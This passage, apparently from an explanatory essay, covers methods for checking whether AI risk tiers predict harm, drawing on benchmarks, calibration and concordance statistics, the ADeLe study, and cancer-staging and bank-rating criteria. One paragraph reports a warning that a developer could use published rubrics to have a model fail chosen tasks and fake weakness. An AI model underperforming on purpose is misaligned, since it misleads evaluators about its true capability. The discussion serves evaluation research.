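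AISI made the opposite mistake with its Zero Energy range, underestimating what AI models could do. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. These two examples show that forecasts of AI's dangers can be too low as well as too high, though they can't establish how accurate experts are in general.

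Forecasts are more useful when the answer will soon be known, because analysts can then measure each forecaster's record and weight their judgements accordingly. But a good record of forecasting next year's results on cyber ranges may not carry over to forecasts about pandemics. The forecasters should not be the people who drew the tier boundaries. If the same experts do both, agreement between the tiers and the forecasts shows only that the experts are consistent.

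### Other benchmarks

Comparing tiers with scores on another benchmark is the easiest check, but the least direct measure of actual harm. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three of its test suites. On the hard challenges in one suite, which uses real software and hardware, Astra succeeded 39 per cent of the time and Sol 17 per cent. Neither solved any of the most difficult, "Elite" challenges. These results are further evidence that Astra belongs above Sol, but they aren't evidence that serious danger begins at the boundary between High and Critical.

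Benchmarks sometimes do predict results on more realistic tests. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks and Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6 per cent, well ahead of GPT-5.4 at 52.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6 per cent. The top two were also the first models to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks.

Checking a tier against an outcome too similar to the test that set it proves little, because the test and the outcome can share the same flaws. Suppose scores on two hacking benchmarks depend on skill at real attacks, a knack for puzzle-like exercises, and luck. If skill at real attacks accounts for 50 per cent of the variation in scores, the knack for puzzles for 40 and luck for 10, the benchmarks will have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.71 with skill at real attacks. If the shares are instead 10, 80 and 10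 per cent, the benchmarks will still have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, but only 0.32 with skill at real attacks. A high correlation between the benchmarks therefore doesn't show how well either one measures skill at real attacks.

A good outcome to check tiers against should therefore differ from the original test in its tasks, its setting and preferably the people who run it. Zero Energy does fairly well by this standard, because it has a more realistic setting than a list of puzzles and AISI ran it independently. It is still a simulated hacking exercise, so it could share weaknesses with OpenAI's own tests, such as the absence of human defenders.

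### When safeguards hide the danger

A high tier triggers safeguards, and if they work, less harm occurs in that tier. For instance, OpenAI's rules for Astra require protections that robustly prevent criminals from using the model to attack hardened systems and that cover its own unauthorised actions. If Astra never contributes to a major attack, that could be because OpenAI overrated the danger or because the protections worked.

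Suppose that, without safeguards, 2 per cent of the models in a lower tier and 20 per cent of those in an upper tier would cause an incident each year. If safeguards applied only to the upper tier prevent 95 per cent of its incidents, its observed rate will be 1 per cent, and it will appear safer than the lower tier. A regulator who then removed the safeguards as unnecessary would see the upper tier's incidents rise twentyfold. Similarly, in medicine, successfully treating the patients whom a test identifies as high-risk makes the test look wrong.

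Analysts could try to correct for the safeguards by dividing the observed rate by the share of incidents that get through. Here, that gives 1 per cent ÷ 0.05, or 20 per cent. But the result depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If they prevent 90 per cent of incidents, the underlying rate is 10 per cent, and if they prevent 98 per cent, it is 50 per cent.

Safeguards can also raise the recorded rate of incidents. Stricter tiers often bring closer monitoring, which uncovers incidents that would have gone unnoticed in a lower tier. Analysts therefore can't assume that the observed rate in a high tier is too low.

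Testing models with their safeguards switched off, as AISI did in its simulations and Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory, is more practical than comparing models just below a boundary with those just above it. The two groups would be almost equally capable, so a sudden drop in harm at the boundary would be a sign that the safeguards were working. But this comparison requires many models near the boundary, and there are too few frontier models for that.

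Whether to switch safeguards off for these checks depends on what the scheme classifies. A capability level should predict what a model can do without its safeguards, while a risk tier that takes safeguards into account, like the ones Caputo and colleagues propose, should predict the harm that remains with them in place. Checking either scheme against the wrong outcome could make it look invalid.

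### Grading the documents instead

Because serious harm is rare, some assessors grade companies' safety frameworks by the commitments they contain. Stelling and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its own decisions, and each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total.

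Each criterion receives a score from 0 per cent, if the framework doesn't mention it, to 100 per cent, if the framework fully satisfies it. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers made the initial judgements and two others reviewed them. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so companies and outsiders can challenge them.

The twelve frameworks scored from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with OpenAI at 33 per cent and a median of 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could improve their frameworks considerably by adopting the best parts of one another's.

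These grades measure how thoroughly a company describes its process, and harm isn't a factor in them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for defining its capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It could also score well while breaking its commitments. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A company with careful practices could also receive a low grade if it published little detail about them.

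Grades also depend on what the assessors count. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while the AI Lab Watch project gives Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. The results differ because AI Lab Watch also considers safety work outside the frameworks.

In principle, researchers could test whether companies with higher grades go on to cause less harm. But with only twelve companies, they would struggle to separate the effect of a good framework from that of having more capable models or more users. Even if they clearly found that well-documented companies are safer, they still wouldn't know whether the models in those companies' higher tiers are more dangerous than the models in their lower tiers.

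## Judging a scheme by overall predictive accuracy

Once analysts have a suitable outcome, they can measure how well the tiers predict it across all cases. The usual measures are concordance, calibration and the Brier score. In the invented example below, a scheme sorted 100 AI systems into three tiers, and analysts recorded which systems caused harm over the following year.

| Tier | Systems | Caused harm | Caused no harm | Observed rate |
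|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Middle | 30 | 6 | 24 | 20% |
| High | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 17 | 83 | 17% |

### Counting pairs

Concordance measures how often a scheme puts the harmful system in the higher tier, across every possible pair of one harmful and one harmless system. Here there are 17 × 83, or 1,411, such pairs.

| Position of the harmful system | Calculation | Pairs |
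|---|---|---|
| Higher tier than the harmless one | 10 × (49 + 24) + 6 × 49 | 1,024 |
| Same tier | 1 × 49 + 6 × 24 + 10 × 10 | 293 |
| Lower tier | 1 × (24 + 10) + 6 × 10 | 94 |

Pairs in the same tier are ties and count one half:

concordance = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all comparable pairs

This gives (1,024 + 146.5) ÷ 1,411, or 0.830. A perfect scheme would score 1, and random assignment would score 0.5 on average. For yes-or-no outcomes like these, concordance equals the AUC, or AUROC, that AI researchers often report.

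### Checking the probabilities

Concordance depends only on the order of the tiers, so it can't show whether a stated risk is right. That is a question of calibration. Suppose the developer had announced in advance that the chance of harm was 1 per cent in the low tier, 10 per cent in the middle and 60 per cent in the high tier. The observed rates were 2, 20 and 50 per cent. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between stated and observed rates, weighting each tier by its share of the systems:

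0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.055

The developer's figures were therefore off by 5.5 percentage points on average, although concordance was still 0.830. Conversely, a forecaster who gave every system a 17 per cent chance of harm would be perfectly calibrated overall but couldn't tell any two systems apart.

Calibration is hard to check where harm is rare. If 5 per cent of systems in the low tier were harmful, a random sample of 50 would have a 28 per cent chance of including no more than one of them.

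The Brier score measures how far the forecasts were from what happened, and depends on both the ordering and the calibration:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − y)²

N is the number of systems, p is the forecast probability that a system will cause harm, and y is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the forecasts equal the observed rates, each harmful system in the middle tier adds (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, and each harmless one adds 0.2², or 0.04. The squared errors total 0.98 in the low tier, 4.80 in the middle tier and 5.00 in the high tier, so the Brier score is 10.78 ÷ 100, or 0.108.

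That number means little without a comparison. Predicting the overall rate of 17 per cent for every system would give a score of 0.141, so the tiers remove about 24 per cent of that error. With the developer's announced figures, the score would be 0.113.

### Why finer schemes score higher

A tied pair earns only half credit, and ties occur whenever a tier contains both harmful and harmless systems. In the example, the 293 ties would limit concordance to 0.896 even if all the other pairs were in the right order. Merging two tiers creates more ties and usually lowers the score further.

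| Scheme | Concordance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Low, middle and high | 0.830 | 0.108 |
| Low, with middle and high merged | 0.766 | 0.119 |
| Low and middle merged, with high | 0.734 | 0.114 |

The three-tier scheme is best on both concordance and the Brier score. The two-tier scheme that keeps the low tier separate comes second on concordance, because it puts more pairs in the right order. The one that keeps the high tier separate comes second on the Brier score, because that tier's rate of harm is furthest from the average.

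A finer scheme should score better if its extra boundaries reflect real differences in risk, but extra boundaries can also improve the score by chance. Suppose half of all systems in a tier cause harm, and an analyst has a sample of 20, ten of them harmful. The analyst splits the 20 at random into two groups of ten and calls whichever group has more harmful systems the higher tier. On average, that group will contain 5.9 harmful systems and the other 4.1. This meaningless split raises concordance among the 20 from 0.50 to 0.59 and improves the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.237.

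The improvement disappears on new systems. Concordance returns to 0.50, and the Brier score worsens to 0.263 because the analyst is forecasting two different rates when there is only one. Whole schemes, like single boundaries, therefore need testing on new cases or by cross-validation. Their calibration needs testing in the same way, because forecasts copied from the observed rates always match the data they came from.

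Testing a scheme on new cases is less informative when there are few of them. Ho and colleagues checked their common index against METR's time horizons on models they had set aside. A single benchmark, FrontierMath, appeared to predict the time horizons better than the index did, with an R² of 0.97 against 0.85. But FrontierMath shared only about ten models with METR's data, and the team warns that high correlations are much easier to get with so few points.

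The invented scheme has the same problem. With 17 harmful systems, the 95 per cent range around its concordance of 0.830 is roughly 0.74 to 0.92. Two schemes with scores of 0.80 and 0.85 on different sets of systems might be equally good. Testing both on the same systems makes the comparison fairer, because some of the chance variation then affects both scores.

### Forecasting success on unfamiliar tasks

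AI researchers have used concordance and calibration to test forecasts of what models can do. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a collection of 16,108 questions and problems from 20 benchmarks, each rated for the demands it places on a model. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, but the method and figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

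The ratings come from 18 rubrics, which describe each level of demand with examples. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. Levels run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, and each step up is meant to cut the share of people who could do the task by a factor of about ten. A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess.

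GPT-4o assigned the levels. To check its work, five people rated samples of 50 tasks for each rubric, with three raters per task, and then met to settle their larger differences. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers generally consider 0.7 good. But all five raters were study authors, and people who hadn't worked on the rubrics might agree with GPT-4o less.

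A model's ability on each scale is the level at which its success curve crosses 50 per cent. For knowledge of natural science, for example, the team bases the curve on the tasks where no other demand is higher than the demand for that knowledge. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scores 4.3 on this scale.

An ability of this kind depends less on the mix of tasks than an average score does. Llama got 62 per cent of the selected science tasks right. If the team had repeated the hardest ones 500 times, Llama's average would have fallen below 40 per cent, but its success rate at each level and its ability would have stayed the same.

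For each of 15 language models, the team trains a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the demand ratings and the model's record of successes and failures. The program then estimates the probability that the model will succeed at a task not in that record. This gives better results than simply predicting that a model will fail whenever a task demands more than its ability.

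Zhou and colleagues compared this program with two others that work from the wording of the tasks. One is a small language model trained to predict success, and the other is a random forest that uses word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The researchers tested all three on new questions from familiar tasks, on withheld tasks, and on withheld benchmarks. The table gives averages across the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate models.

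| | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concordance** | | | |
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Familiar tasks | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| New tasks | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| New benchmarks | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings rank tasks no better than the trained language model does, but their probabilities are more accurate. On unfamiliar tasks, they also rank better. Given one task from a new benchmark that a model completed and one that it failed, the demand ratings assign the completed task a higher probability of success about three times in four. Word embeddings do slightly worse than chance. A model's average score, the usual basis for such forecasts, would do no better than chance (a concordance of 0.5)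 because it gives every task the same probability.

Even the best method loses accuracy on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Concordance for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the collection contains too few tasks hard enough to challenge the strongest models. That shortage would matter more for 2026 models, which are far more capable than o1.

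ADeLe predicts whether a model will succeed at a task, not whether anyone will come to harm. Its tasks are mostly exam-style problems in subjects such as mathematics, law and chemistry, with answers that a program can check. The study doesn't sort models into risk tiers, but it is a useful example of how to test a scheme because the team set aside whole benchmarks for testing and compared ADeLe's forecasts with serious alternatives. Zhou and colleagues complain that safety evaluations refer to capability levels that nobody has defined or put on a scale.

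Zhou and colleagues warn that a developer could also use the published rubrics to choose which tasks its model should fail, giving a powerful model a believable record of weakness. A program trained on that record might pass every test of accuracy and still badly underestimate what the model can do once the developer stops holding it back.

### Extending the forecasts

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) improves on part of the method by replacing the rough tenfold rule with estimates of how many people in the world could complete each task. The estimates start from real human results, and a language model helps adjust those results for differences between the people tested and the world's population.

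Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, use the demand ratings to test models with fewer questions. They run a model on a small, varied set of questions and estimate its score on the whole benchmark. With 0.25 per cent of the questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, their estimates were wrong by 3.2 percentage points on average. This would help an evaluator who needs to place many models on a scale quickly, but an error of 3 points could still put a model on the wrong side of a nearby boundary.

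Harm depends on how a model tends to behave as well as on what it can do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, try to measure these tendencies, which they call propensities. More ability normally helps a model complete a task, but too much or too little of a propensity can make it fail. For example, a model might have to choose between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15, but an overly cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would gamble on the $500.

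The team therefore replaces the single S-shaped curve with the product of a rising curve and a falling one, so that success is most likely when the propensity is within a certain band. In tests on six families of models, propensities measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks the team had held back. Using abilities and propensities together gave better predictions than using either alone. The four propensities were risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red or blue, and a readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. None of these directly measures danger, but the same approach might eventually work for a tendency to deceive or to exceed instructions.

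A forecast for a model may not apply to a product built on it. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) points out that tools and external memory can make up for a model's weaknesses. A scheme that assigns tiers to whole systems would need to test the systems themselves.

### The case for overall accuracy

Overall accuracy uses all the data, which is valuable when harmful outcomes are rare. Comparing only the middle and high tiers in the invented scheme would ignore half of the systems, including the low-tier system that caused harm. A good measure should count a serious incident in a tier that supposedly needs no safeguards.

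The same measures can also compare schemes that classify the same systems but have no matching tier boundaries. For example, one scheme might have three tiers based on expected harm and another five based on capability. Analysts could calculate a Brier score for each scheme if every tier came with a probability of harm.

The Brier score also penalises needless tiers when it is calculated on new cases. The random split made forecasts worse because it replaced one correct rate with two wrong ones. On average, a meaningless split does not change concordance on new cases, so analysts who want to discourage needless tiers should report the Brier score as well.

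### When easy cases dominate

A scheme can achieve high overall accuracy by getting easy cases right, even though hardly anyone needs a scheme for those. In the invented example, 500 of the 1,411 pairs are easy cases that match a low-tier system with a high-tier one, and the scheme puts 98 per cent of these in the right order.

The result also depends on which systems the analysts include. Suppose they add 900 spell-checkers to the low tier, none of which causes harm. Concordance rises from 0.830 to 0.959, although the scheme is no better at telling apart the systems people were worried about. The Brier score falls from 0.108 to 0.011, mostly because harm is now rarer. A developer could make its scheme look excellent by testing it on many obviously safe products.

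The spell-checkers also make a serious flaw harder to see. Among the original 100 systems, merging the middle and high tiers lowers concordance by 0.064. With the spell-checkers included, the same merger lowers it by only 0.005, from 0.959 to 0.953. Systems in the high tier cause harm two and a half times as often as those in the middle tier, but an analyst might conclude from the smaller drop that the boundary between them hardly matters.

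The Brier score is also poorly suited to rare disasters. If one system in 1,000 causes a catastrophe, a forecaster who calls all of them perfectly safe gets a score of 0.001, almost the same as one who correctly gives each a 0.1 per cent chance of causing one. The score counts a missed catastrophe as one wrong forecast among 1,000, however many people die.

Analysts can limit the influence of easy cases by choosing test systems whose tier is in doubt and by reporting results for neighbouring tiers separately. In the example, 300 comparable pairs have one system from the middle tier and one from the high tier. The harmful system is in the high tier in 240 of them, compared with the 150 we would expect if the two tiers were equally dangerous. Adding spell-checkers to the low tier doesn't change these numbers.

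## Judging a scheme by how well its tiers separate

A company applies the same safeguards to every system in a tier. One way to judge a scheme is therefore to check whether the systems in each tier need the same safeguards, and whether those in the next tier need different ones.

Cancer staging illustrates what can go wrong when a tier contains cases that need different treatment. Throat cancers caused by the human papillomavirus usually respond well to treatment, so doctors have tried milder treatments, but with little success in large trials. *A Proposal for HPV-Associated Oropharyngeal Carcinoma in the Ninth Edition Clinical TNM* (2025) suggests that one reason may be a subset of patients in stages I and II who do badly. Doctors can't tell from a stage's average outcome that it includes such patients.

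### Three properties to test

Tiers separate well when outcomes are similar within each tier, differ between adjacent tiers, and worsen on average at each step up (monotonic ordering). Analysts can test these three conditions separately. Tiers with harm rates of 2, 20 and 21 per cent are in the right order, but the upper two barely differ. Rates of 2, 30 and 15 per cent differ clearly, but the top tier has a lower rate than the middle one. Rates of 2, 20 and 50 per cent meet both of these conditions, but half of the middle tier could have a rate of 2 per cent and the other half 38 per cent.

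Bowel cancer staging is a real case of tiers in the wrong order. Kong, Li and colleagues (2018) set out to revise the staging system in *A modified TNM staging system for non-metastatic colorectal cancer*. The system put patients in stage III if the cancer had reached their lymph nodes but not distant organs, however shallow the tumour was. Patients in the mildest part of stage III often lived longer than those in stage II, who had deeper tumours and clear lymph nodes. Doctors strongly advise chemotherapy for stage III but not for everyone in stage II.

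Chemotherapy could explain the reversal, just as safeguards can make a high AI tier look safe. Kong and colleagues think it doesn't, partly because the same reversal appears in rectal cancer, where patients in both stages usually get the same treatment. They used half of 115,377 patient records to regroup the combinations of tumour depth and lymph node involvement into new stages. In the other half, survival worsened with each higher stage. But concordance for three-year survival rose only from 0.617 to 0.633, so it would have been hard to tell from concordance alone that the old stages were out of order.

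### Four criteria from cancer staging

Doctors describe a cancer by the extent of the tumour (T), its spread to lymph nodes (N) and its spread to distant organs (M), and group the combinations into stages. *A comparison of published head and neck stage groupings in carcinomas* (Groome, Schulze and colleagues, 2001) proposed four criteria for judging the groups.

| Criterion | What a good scheme achieves |
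|---|---|
| Hazard consistency | The TNM combinations within a stage have similar survival |
| Hazard discrimination | Survival differs from stage to stage |
| Outcome prediction, later called explained variation | The stages predict well who will be cured |
| Balance | Patients are spread evenly across the stages |

Groome and colleagues applied the criteria to eight schemes, using the records of 556 Norwegian patients with mouth cancer, and combined the results into a score from 0 (best) to 7 (worst). A different scheme came first on each criterion. The best scheme overall scored 1.66, and the official scheme of the time scored worst, at 6.50. It was also the only one of the eight designed without studying outcomes. AI companies have mostly had to design their tiers the same way, because they have so few outcomes to study.

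A 2015 refinement of these criteria relies mainly on comparing how well different statistical models fit the data. Xu, Su and Zhu (2021) provide software for it in *remss*, and the formulas are in the code in *Hazard consistency measurement* (2019), *Hazard discrimination measurement* (2021) and *Balance measurement*.

Two of the formulas use the likelihood, L, which is roughly the probability that a model gives to the outcomes that actually occurred. The quantity −2 log L falls as the fit improves. For g subgroups and k tiers,

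hazard consistency = [(−2 log L_tiers) − (−2 log L_subgroups)] ÷ (g − k)

The L_tiers model has one risk level per tier, and the L_subgroups model has one per subgroup. If the subgroups within a tier have similar risk, modelling them separately hardly improves the fit, and the score is low. Even then, the score averages about 1 in large samples, because a model with more categories always fits the same data slightly better by chance.

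The same calculation works for yes-or-no outcomes. In the earlier example of 100 AI systems, 6 of the 30 in the middle tier caused harm. Suppose one of the six was among the 15 systems with the lowest test scores in that tier, and the other five were among the 15 with the highest. Treating these halves as separate subgroups reduces −2 log L from 67.6 to 64.0. There are four subgroups and three tiers, so the hazard consistency score is 3.6.

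The formula for discrimination compares the tiers with a straight-line trend:

hazard discrimination = [(−2 log L_trend) − (−2 log L_tiers)] ÷ (k − 2)

In the L_trend model, the logarithm of the risk must change by the same amount at each step. A low score therefore means that the steps are even, but not necessarily large. Tiers with identical risks would score low, because a flat line fits them perfectly. The formula would also penalise a safety scheme that deliberately reserved its top tier for systems far more dangerous than the rest.

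Balance is the average gap between the number of cases in a tier, n_j, and an equal share of all N cases, divided by that equal share:

balance = (1/k) × Σ|n_j − N/k| ÷ (N/k)

Tiers of 50, 30 and 20 systems differ from an equal share of 33.3 by an average of 11.1, which gives a balance score of 0.33. An even split would score 0.

### A published scorecard

Qiu, Pang and colleagues (2021) used this refined method in *Evaluating the prognostic contributions of TNM classifications and building novel staging schemes* to compare four schemes for a rare cancer of the middle ear. One scheme staged patients without distant spread by tumour extent alone. The other three, AHR-I to AHR-III, combined tumour extent with lymph node involvement in different ways. The table shows the results for deaths from the cancer itself, with rescaled scores in brackets, from 0 for the best scheme to 1 for the worst.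 AHR-II had the same results as the scheme based on tumour extent.

| | Tumour extent | AHR-I | AHR-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard consistency | 0.30 (0.23) | 0.10 (0) | 1.00 (1) |
| Hazard discrimination | 0.87 (0.10) | 0.54 (0) | 3.81 (1) |
| Likelihood difference | 5.03 (0.23) | 5.24 (0) | 4.33 (1) |
| Explained variation | 10.31% (0.21) | 10.70% (0) | 8.83% (1) |
| Balance | 0.64 (0) | 0.69 (0.27) | 0.83 (1) |
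| Weighted total | 0.54 | 0.27 | 4.00 |

The refinement added likelihood difference, which measures how much the fit improves when the stages are included in a model that already has factors such as age. The totals match a weighting that gives likelihood difference and explained variation half the weight of the other criteria. The published table lists AHR-III's rescaled balance as 0, but AHR-III's total of 4.00 is possible only if that figure is 1.

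AHR-I ranked first, but the evidence for it is weak. Qiu and colleagues designed and judged the AHR schemes using the same 214 patients. Only 20 had known spread to the lymph nodes, and for 81 the records didn't show whether there was any. None of the consistency scores is above 1, so even AHR-III, the worst of the four, scored no worse than a scheme with perfectly uniform stages would by chance.

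The totals also depend on which schemes are compared. Without AHR-III, the tumour-extent scheme's total would rise from 0.54 to 3.00 and AHR-I's from 0.27 to 1.00. A developer could therefore make its preferred scheme look nearly as good as the winner by adding a very poor one to the comparison.

The discrimination scores are misleading in the way expected from the formula. For deaths from all causes, the tumour-extent scheme had a nearly perfect score of 0.09. Yet five-year survival was 63 per cent for patients with the least extensive tumours and 62 per cent for those in the next category. After adjustment for age and other factors, the second group's death rate was 1.9 times the first's, but the 95 per cent range was 0.78 to 4.70, so the two rates could easily have been the same.

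A single total also hides disagreements between the criteria. In an example with 504 simulated patients, Xu and colleagues find that one scheme is best on consistency and another on discrimination. The second has the better total (1.16 against 1.41, where lower is better), but only because its stages are more equal in size. Without the balance criterion, its total would still be 1.16, while the first scheme's would fall to 0.41.

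Balance, meaning similar numbers of systems in each tier, is a poor goal for AI safety because dangerous systems are likely to be rare, and less dangerous ones shouldn't be placed in the top tier just to fill it. Balance is useful to medical researchers, who need enough patients in each stage to compare treatments.

### What bank supervisors ask of rating grades

Banks sort borrowers into grades and estimate a probability of default for each grade. These estimates help determine how much capital banks must hold against losses. A bank with nearly all its borrowers in one grade may not be distinguishing between good and bad risks, so supervisors also look at how many borrowers are in each grade, though they don't ask for equal numbers.

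The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires at least seven grades for companies and similar borrowers that haven't defaulted. If a bank puts a large share of them in a single grade, it must provide convincing evidence that the grade covers a reasonably narrow range of default risk. Under guidelines the European Banking Authority issued in 2017, borrowers in the same grade should have reasonably similar default risk, and the ranges of risk in different grades should not overlap significantly.

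The European Central Bank's 2019 instructions for reporting validation results use a version of the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each grade's share of borrowers, to measure concentration. For three tiers containing 50, 30 and 20 per cent of cases, the basic index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. It would be 0.33 for three equal tiers and 1 if every case were in the same tier. The instructions also call for the AUC across all borrowers and a comparison of each grade's defaults with the bank's estimate, so a good overall ranking can't make up for a badly estimated grade.

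The supervisors' approach to concentration suits AI better than Groome's balance score does. Suppose a scheme has 950 systems in its low tier, 30 in the middle and 20 at the top, and most of those in the low tier are spell-checkers. Its balance score is 1.23, close to the worst possible 1.33 for three tiers. A bank supervisor would ask whether the 950 systems are all about equally safe. If they are, there is no reason to divide them. Banks can answer such questions because they have years of default records on thousands of loans, but developers of the most capable AI models lack comparable data.

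### When "homogeneity" means something else

Many papers on cancer staging report homogeneity, or similarity within a stage, using a statistic that doesn't measure it. Bednarsch, Czigany and colleagues (2020), in *Prognostic evaluation of HCC patients undergoing surgical resection*, define homogeneity as small differences in survival among patients in the same stage. But they measure it with the likelihood ratio χ², which is how much −2 log L improves when a model includes the stages. Kong and colleagues do the same.

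In the example of 100 AI systems, −2 log L is 91.2 if the model ignores the tiers and 67.6 if it includes them, so the likelihood ratio χ² is 23.6. The calculation uses only the totals for each tier, so it can't detect differences within a tier. The result would be 23.6 whether the six harmful systems in the middle tier were split one and five between its lower-scoring and higher-scoring halves or three and three.

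On a given set of cases, tiers that explain more of the variation in outcomes have less variation within them on average, so the statistic gives some indication of how alike the outcomes within tiers are. But it describes the scheme as a whole, so it can miss one badly mixed tier when the others are uniform.

The names of these criteria are used so loosely that their meanings can change within a single paper. The abstract of *Prognosis Evaluation in Patients with Hepatocellular Carcinoma after Hepatectomy* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2014) uses the likelihood ratio to measure homogeneity and a test for linear trend to measure monotonic ordering. The results section uses the likelihood ratio to measure discriminatory ability, the trend test to measure homogeneity, and concordance to measure monotonic ordering. *Number and ratio of metastatic lymph nodes impacts the prognosis* uses Groome's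 terms, but measures hazard consistency with a likelihood ratio and hazard discrimination with concordance. Anyone who borrows these methods for AI tiers should identify each measure by its calculation rather than its name.

### Why explained variation can mislead

Explained variation is easiest to calculate when each case has a numerical outcome, such as the cost of the damage it caused. The usual measure, η² (eta squared), is the share of the total variation in outcomes that lies between tiers:

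η² = Σ n_j(m_j − m)² ÷ Σ(y_i − m)²

Here y_i is the outcome for case i, m is the average of all outcomes, and m_j is the average in tier j, which has n_j cases. A value of 1 means all cases within each tier have the same outcome, and 0 means all tiers have the same average.

The table compares two invented schemes with three cases in each tier. In Scheme A, the outcomes average 5, and their squared distances from that average add up to 60. Differences between tiers account for 54 of that 60, so η² is 54 ÷ 60, or 0.90. In Scheme B, they account for 266 out of 278, so η² is 0.96.

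| | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in the lower tier | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Outcomes in the middle tier | 4, 5, 6 | 12, 13, 14 |
| Outcomes in the upper tier | 7, 8, 9 | 12, 14, 16 |
| η² for all three tiers | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| η² for the lower and middle tiers only | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| η² for the middle and upper tiers only | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| η² if the middle and upper tiers are merged | 0.68 | 0.95 |

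Scheme B has the higher η², but its middle and upper tiers overlap. Two of the three outcomes in the upper tier also occur in the middle one. Its η² is high because the lower tier is so far from the other two that their overlap hardly affects the value. Merging the two overlapping tiers would reduce η² by less than 0.01, while merging Scheme A's middle and upper tiers would reduce it by more than 0.2.

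When outcomes are yes-or-no and the forecasts equal the observed rates, η² is the share of the Brier score's error that the tiers remove. That share was 24 per cent in the example of 100 systems. Explained variation is therefore a measure of overall predictive accuracy and can miss the same faults as other such measures, although Groome lists it alongside consistency and discrimination.

To find an overlap like the one in Scheme B, analysts have to compare every adjacent pair of tiers, and their conclusions have to match the results. Liu and colleagues write that survival differed significantly between all adjacent stages in the three liver cancer schemes they compared. But their table gives a P-value of 0.102 for stages III and IV of the TNM scheme, where median survival was 13 and 11 months.

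### Looking inside a tier

If cutting a score into tiers has lost nothing important, the score should be of little further use within a tier. Analysts can check this by calculating the score's concordance within each tier. A value near 0.5 means that the score ranks the tier's cases no better than chance, and a high value means that the tier groups together cases whose risks the score could have distinguished.

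*Efficacy of Lymph Node Location-Number Hybrid Staging System on the Prognosis* reports how well a rating based on the number and location of affected lymph nodes ranked stomach cancer patients within the same stage. Concordance was 0.520 in stage I, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Few stage I patients have affected lymph nodes, so the rating could barely distinguish between them. Concordance was 0.623 in stage II and 0.621 in stage III, so patients in the same stage still had noticeably different prospects.

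If risk rises steadily with the score, the score will still rank systems by risk within each tier. This matters only if it would change what someone does. In the middle tier of the AI example, the lower-scoring half had a harm rate of 7 per cent and the higher-scoring half 33 per cent. Knowing only which half a system is in gives a concordance of 0.71 within the tier. Under the costs used earlier to decide how many tiers to have, a developer should monitor a system's users if the probability of harm is above 5 per cent, and also delay its release if the probability is above 30 per cent. A developer who relied on the tier's average of 20 per cent would only monitor users, and so would release the higher-scoring systems too early.

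By contrast, suppose the risks in a low tier range from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The score might rank those systems very well, but none of them would need monitoring, and dividing the tier would only complicate the scheme. A concordance of 0.5 isn't conclusive either, because the systems may differ in some way the score doesn't measure. For instance, all the systems in a tier could have the same hacking ability, but only some might be able to act without human approval.

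### Significance and sample size

Researchers often check a tier by testing whether its subgroups differ significantly. *Proposal and validation of a modified staging system* did this for stomach cancer. Under the seventh edition of the official system, subgroups differed significantly within each of stages IIIA, IIIB and IIIC (all P < 0.001). Under the eighth edition, the differences were still significant within IIIA and IIIB, but not within IIIC (P = 0.364). This suggests that the new IIIC is more uniform, but the study may have had too few patients to detect a real difference.

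Statistical significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference. *The New American Joint Committee on Cancer/International Union Against Cancer Staging System* acknowledges this limitation for tests both within and between stages. An earlier study of nearly 10,000 patients showed that the seventh edition improved homogeneity, but this study had fewer patients and could hardly detect significant homogeneity.

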